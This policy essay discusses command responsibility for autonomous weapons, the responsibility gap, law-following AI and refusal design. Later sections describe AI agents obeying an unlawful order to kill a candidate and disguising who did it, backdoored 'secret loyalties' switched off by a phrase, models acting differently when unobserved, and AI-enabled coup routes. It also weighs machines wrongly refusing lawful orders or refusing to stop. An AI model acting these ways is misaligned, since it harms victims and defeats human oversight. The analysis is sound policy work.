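Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of a crime that subordinates committed, even without ordering it. The doctrine applies at every level, from a front-line officer to a commander in chief, and to the senior civilians who run the military. Miller, a US Army lawyer, sets out the law in *Command Responsibility*. The table shows how the doctrine applies when soldiers shoot prisoners and when a drone attacks a school by mistake.

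| What a prosecutor must show | Soldiers shoot prisoners | A drone attacks a school |
|---|---|---|
| A superior and a subordinate | The captain commands the soldiers | The captain controls the drone, but it is equipment |
| A crime by the subordinate | Murder | None by the drone |
| The superior knew or should have known | The captain had heard of earlier shootings | The captain had seen a report of similar errors |
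| The superior failed to prevent or punish it | The captain did nothing | The captain could have grounded the drone, but could not punish it |

The knowledge requirement applies fairly well to machines. Commanders must seek out reasonably available information, and they may not rely on assurances from superiors or subordinates that they should have known were unreliable. A captain who never opened a drone's test report would therefore have a poor excuse for not knowing what it said.

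The main difficulty is that the doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Murder requires a guilty mind, and criminal law places its duties on people. If the drone has committed no crime, the captain has not failed to prevent one. The army can't punish the drone either, because grounding it or retraining its software only repairs it, even though this may well prevent another attack.

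The doctrine still covers the people who operate the machine and their commanders. An operator who knowingly sends a drone to attack a crowd of civilians has committed a crime, and a captain who learns of it and does nothing can be liable.

A commander can also be directly responsible for choosing a weapon and deciding how to use it, even if no subordinate did anything wrong. Miller explains that the duty to take precautions requires a commander who could gain the same military advantage with several weapons to use the one that puts civilians at least risk. An officer who releases drones over a market road, knowing that they cannot tell buses from army trucks, has launched an indiscriminate attack.

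This fits much better, but most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Command responsibility also covers a superior who should have known. An officer who carelessly misreads a test report may be liable under neither, because the drone committed no crime and the officer did not mean to hit civilians. American military law partly fills this gap with lesser offences such as dereliction of duty, which can be committed through negligence. The military can also remove an officer from command without a trial.

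### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some critics of autonomous weapons think the problem goes deeper than the wording of particular offences. They argue that these weapons create a "responsibility gap", in which a wrongful killing occurs and nobody can fairly be blamed. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a weapon wrongly kills civilians, somebody should answer for it.
2. The machine cannot, because it has no guilty mind and nobody can meaningfully punish it.
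3. People should answer only for what they could have foreseen and prevented.
4. An autonomous weapon may do something that nobody could have foreseen or prevented.
5. In that case nobody answers, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

The usual reply is that a commander who fields an unpredictable weapon is already at fault. A person who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground can easily foresee that it may bite a child, even without knowing which one. Similarly, a commander who knows that a drone behaves erratically can foresee that it may hit something it shouldn't. The commander is at fault for launching it near civilians, even before it picks a target. If the commander didn't know because nobody had tested the drone properly, the officials who approved it are at fault.

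This reply also shows a tension among the critics' arguments. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes another common objection, that some autonomous weapons are too unpredictable for their general use to satisfy the duty of precaution. This objection is to the weapons themselves, not to poor decisions about them. But if it is right about a particular weapon, anyone who puts that weapon into general use is breaking the law, so somebody is to blame.

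The harder case is when engineers have tested a weapon well and a commander uses it within sensible limits, but it still does something nobody expected. Miller accepts that the commander would probably not be liable. He compares the case to a satellite-guided bomb that hits a house instead of a bunker because its guidance fails. This is a tragedy but probably not a violation, because the crew reasonably relied on the bomb's accuracy. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly places AI in a line of weapons, from long-range artillery to strategic bombing, that put distance between people who use force and those who suffer it. It argues that AI speeds up this trend without changing the moral structure that governs it.

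Miller adds that an error is unforeseeable only once. After that, the commander must have it investigated and take reasonable steps to stop it happening again. A commander who carries on regardless may be criminally liable.

This is persuasive for a bomb with a faulty fin, but with AI it is harder to say what counts as the same error. Suppose a drone mistakes a grain truck for a rocket launcher in June and a school bus for one in August. Unless investigators can find out why the software made each mistake, they may be unable to tell whether it made the same error twice. If the software was updated between the two attacks, an army could argue that the August drone was a new system with no history of errors. A hundred drones running the same software could also make the same error for the first time in the same minute. An army that took Miller's reply seriously would group errors by type, carry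 the record over from one version to the next, and treat an error by one drone as a warning to every commander who uses the software.

Even then, blame can be divided among so many people that nobody seems guilty enough to punish. Perhaps a tester skipped the trials in snow, an official approved the drone in a hurry, a commander trusted the approval and an operator had nine seconds to look at the screen. Contrary to the gap argument, people did do something wrong here, but a court-martial might still convict no one. The government could pay the victims' families and repair the drone, but neither would do much to make officials more careful in future.

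### Command responsibility as a test of control

Miller's main proposal is to use command responsibility as a standard for designing weapons. Diplomats have long argued about "meaningful human control", which some states take to mean direct control of every action and others take much more loosely. Miller would define it as the control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. Commanders do not pull every trigger, so they would not need to approve every shot. They would need to be able to do three things:

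- understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces
- limit at least when and where it operates
- find out why it did something unexpected

His example is an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for them slightly more often than a person would. A commander might confine it to stretches of road far from any town, use it only when traffic is light, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. That would free attack helicopters, whose crews are better at telling fighters from civilians, to support the infantry in the towns. To use the weapon closer to a town, the commander would need further controls, such as areas where it may not fire. In the town's streets, a person might have to supervise it.

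Miller thinks a commander might need few controls if the weapon made far fewer mistakes than people do. In that case, the duty of precaution might even favour using it. The amount of control in his scheme depends on test results and on where the weapon is used, which is more useful to a planner than a general demand for "appropriate" judgment.

The scheme is less strict than NSPM-11 about recall, because it could allow a weapon that nobody can recall if its commander had limited it well beforehand. But it also requires that someone be able to explain an error, which NSPM-11 does not explicitly require. Miller thinks that if nobody could, commanders would have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. This requirement would be hard for current AI models to meet, because their makers often cannot explain a particular answer.

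Miller also suggests that commanders could be criminally liable under the doctrine of command responsibility if they failed to prevent a weapon's wrongful use of force. This stretches the doctrine, because the weapon is not a subordinate and has committed no crime. His three requirements are more convincing as a test that a weapon must pass before a commander accepts it.

### When one command builds the drones and another uses them

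Miller assumes the commander who uses a weapon can find out how it works. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could make that harder, because it would supply the drones and robots while regional commanders do most of the military's fighting. Vincent reports that the Pentagon has approved the new command's mission to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" unmanned systems and to "deliver persistent combat power". The second phrase could mean that the command will hand drones to other commanders or send its own crews to fight. The memo she obtained does not specify who will command the drones in battle.

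Suppose the new command tests a drone in the Arizona desert, where it makes few errors, then gives it to a regional commander who uses it over farmland. The drone mistakes a tractor under a net for a rocket launcher and kills four farm workers. The builders knew they had tested it only in desert, but the regional commander, who did not know about the tests, chose the mission. A prosecutor looking for one person with both the knowledge and the control would find nobody below the secretary of defense.

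Miller discusses a similar case, in which a higher headquarters gives a commander inaccurate information about a weapon's reliability. The higher commander might face discipline for failing to train subordinates, and the lower one might still be liable if he or she should have known better. But the new command would be the regional commander's peer, so it would have no general duty to train the regional commander's staff, and the regional commander could not order it to hand over its data.

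*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), an Army War College monograph, proposes four conditions for using lethal autonomous weapons: certification, authority, restriction and accountability. These suggest how the drone's builder and the regional commander could divide the work. The builder would certify the drone and list the circumstances in which it had been tested. The commander would authorise each use and restrict it to those circumstances. Each would be accountable for their own part. The builder would also have to warn every user of a newly discovered fault within hours, and users would have to report errors back. Somebody would need the power to ground every drone of that type.

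Special Operations Command offers a precedent for deciding who commands in battle. It also trains its own forces and buys much of their equipment, but by law the regional commander normally commands their missions unless the President or the secretary directs otherwise. Congress could write the same rule for drone crews, but it may not have the chance before the new command starts work, which is due by 1 October 2027. Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote in the memo that if Congress does not pass legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Such a delegation could move budgets and staff quickly but still leave it unclear who answers for the tractor.

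### What obedient machines would remove

A different problem arises if the commander is not trying to obey the law. Soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, such as one to shoot prisoners, and if they carry it out, they cannot use the order as a defence. The rule covers only obvious cases because an army could not function if every private weighed the legality of every order.

AI can make an unlawful order look ordinary. In *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, Walker-Munro asks whether military personnel must disobey unlawful orders involving an autonomous system. If a pilot receives coordinates and an AI assessment that a building is a barracks, the order may look lawful even if the building is a school. The duty to disobey would do little to prevent that kind of mistake, and it matters more when an order is plainly criminal.

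Even then, it is an unreliable safeguard. At My Lai in 1968, some American soldiers refused to shoot Vietnamese villagers, but many others obeyed. Still, a leader who wants to use an army for a crime usually needs many people, any of whom may refuse or tell somebody, and AI reduces the number needed. If each person had a 1% chance of refusing or reporting a criminal order, at least one member of a targeting staff of 2,000, the size needed in 2003, almost certainly would. Among the 20 people who can now do that work with Maven, the chance is only about 18%. This calculation assumes that each person decides independently, whereas soldiers copy one another, but a smaller staff still means fewer opportunities for somebody to object.

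O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a president who is losing an election in 2032 secretly orders "Cyber SEAL Team Six", a group of AI agents, to kill the rival candidate. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge, and imitate foreign hackers to hide who did it. Human troops would have had a duty to refuse the order and reason to fear prison if they obeyed. That fear matters more since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Trump v. United States*, because some of the dissenting justices thought it would protect a president who gave such an order. Scholars disagree about whether that reading is correct.

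O'Keefe and colleagues call agents that are loyal without regard to the law "AI henchmen". They propose "law-following AI" instead: agents that pursue their users' goals but refuse illegal orders and won't use illegal methods to carry out lawful ones. They would make AI agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily rights, because the law currently places duties only on people and organisations. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) regards this idea as their central innovation and looks for parallels in existing law, including Spain's.

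In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that Congress could fund AI agents for government use only if an agency first proved, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. The two writers feel most strongly about domestic powers such as surveillance, policing and prisons, though the longer article also includes the military and intelligence agencies. The agents would not have to obey every law, since it is much more important that they refrain from murder than from jaywalking.

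The same concern underlies *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. Leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, or at least not to resist. Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI could end this dependence in three ways. A head of state could replace people with machines personally loyal to him or her. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a few people could get sole access to the most powerful AI and use it to plan and carry out a takeover.

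This is a forecast, and today's armed forces are far from meeting its conditions. Drones need people to arm, fuel and repair them, and a few thousand drones could not run a country whose officials and workers refused to cooperate. But the argument is still useful now. Each time a service replaces a crew with software, it could ask whether the crew was also a check on unlawful orders, and whether anything has replaced that check.

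The secret loyalty would be especially hard to deal with. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn that an agent might pass every test of lawfulness and still contain a back door that lets a particular phrase switch off its restraint. They also ask how anyone could know whether an agent obeys the law as carefully when nobody is watching. This is already a practical question because recent models often suspect that they are being tested.

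### Why a refusing machine could be dangerous too

A machine that can refuse unlawful orders can also refuse lawful ones. Schieman's *LAWS and the Law* gives three reasons the laws of war are hard for a machine to follow. The rules come in different kinds, their words vary in meaning, and applying them requires reasoning about a whole situation. The ban on "excessive" civilian harm illustrates all three, since its meaning depends on how much a target matters to the rest of the battle.

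However, AI has become much better at legal reasoning. OpenAI's models went from a B at best on law school exams in 2022 to several A+ grades in 2025 (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). Heller (2023) also objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human who perceives accurately and thinks rationally, when the fair comparison is with a tired officer at the end of a long shift.

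Wrong or missing facts are a bigger obstacle than the law to having a machine refuse unlawful orders. Even a machine with perfect legal knowledge would not have saved the school at Minab if it had relied on the same outdated database as the planners. A machine might also refuse a sound order because it lacked a report that the commander had seen.

If unlawful orders were rare, most of the orders that even a fairly accurate machine refused would be lawful. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 orders are unlawful, and that the machine refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. It would correctly refuse 9 orders and wrongly refuse about 100, so roughly 11 of every 12 refusals would be mistakes. Officers would soon learn to ignore the refusals or look for ways around them. This is a good reason to have machines follow the rule for soldiers and refuse only manifestly unlawful orders.

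Enemies would also try to trigger refusals. They already put weapons near schools and hospitals because they expect soldiers to hold back. But soldiers differ, and one who has seen this tactic before may look more closely, whereas a thousand drones with the same software would all react the same way. If an enemy found a marking that made one drone refuse, it could paint that marking on all its trucks. Keeping the details secret would help until the enemy captured a drone and tested it.

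A weapon that refuses orders is also less controllable, at least for the officer giving them. NSPM-11 requires systems to be steerable, and the D.C. Circuit has counted a supplier's trained refusals as a form of manipulation. The government could avoid a conflict with suppliers by deciding itself what its machines should refuse. It should also distinguish between refusing to attack and refusing to stop. If a drone refuses to bomb a building, the commander can still use another weapon or reconsider, but if it keeps attacking after an order to stop, the commander has lost control of it entirely. With some exceptions, such as air defence, a machine could be allowed to refuse an order to attack but never an order to stop.

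Holland Michel objects in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* that preventing people from breaking the law is not the same as enabling them to comply with it. If a drone refuses to bomb a crowded market, the officer who ordered the attack has neither broken the law nor obeyed it, but has done "some third thing" that has no name. Holland Michel thinks lawful use of such weapons depends on people's capacity to follow the law, and that these refusals weaken that capacity.

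The people in the market would not care about the distinction, and it would be strange to let them die to preserve an officer's agency. But a practical version of the objection is harder to dismiss, because officers who expect the drone to refuse every unlawful target have less reason to check the targets themselves. If the drone then misses one, for instance because its map is out of date, no one else is checking for the mistake.

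It is also unclear whose interpretation of the law the machine should follow. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict what a court would decide, but acknowledge that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. Decisions about targets in wartime are a clear example. The President can issue interpretations that bind the whole executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. In 2002 the department's lawyers approved interrogation methods that included waterboarding, in opinions that the department later withdrew. A machine that followed official interpretations would have cooperated. If it had rejected them, it would have put its trainers' judgement above that of elected officials, which is also hard to defend.

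### Halting and asking another person

Many of these problems shrink if a refusal is not final. A machine that flagged an order as unlawful would pause, give its reason, and refer the order to another person. That person could correct its facts, agree with it, or tell it to go ahead. Wrong refusals would delay missions instead of stopping them. At ten minutes each, the 109 refusals in the earlier example would take about 18 hours to review, a modest amount for 10,000 orders.

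The reviewer must not be the officer who gave the order, or the referral would be little more than that officer confirming it. The reviewer should have the rank to cancel the order, advice from a lawyer, and access to a source that the machine did not use. This suits planned strikes but not missile defence, where there is no time for a referral.

A referral would also help with the responsibility gap. An officer who confirms an attack after a written warning that the building may be a school cannot easily claim later that they didn't know. The record would show that one person knew of the risk and had the power to stop the attack.

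The arrangement fails if the unlawful order comes from the top. In the story of the campaign bus, the agents can't refer the president's order to a superior because the president has none. An AI system should therefore refuse a short list of acts, such as killing a political opponent or using force to stop an election, no matter who orders them, and should send a record to an inspector general and to Congress. Such a short list would rarely interfere with a real military operation, and judging those cases would require little legal subtlety. Someone could still hide the purpose of an order, so an agent that refuses to kill a candidate might agree to "test the security" of a bus.

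An AI system could also question an order without refusing it. Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether the duty to take all feasible precautions requires commanders to use available AI to question human decisions routinely. A program that only warned an officer that a target file was nine years old would leave the officer in charge. If such a program were cheap and reliable, it would be hard to argue that using it was infeasible.

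All of this depends on people willing to enforce it. In his part of Nguyen and Horowitz, Horowitz supports the memorandum's emphasis on human accountability but argues that it works only if the people enforcing it "respect institutional checks and balances". A president can pardon an officer who obeyed a criminal order, and a secretary can remove one who refused. Officials could also get around refusals built into software by buying a more obedient model or having the refusals trained out of the next version. The funding condition that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose would make that unlawful, but Congress would still have to discover the violation and be prepared to cut off the money.
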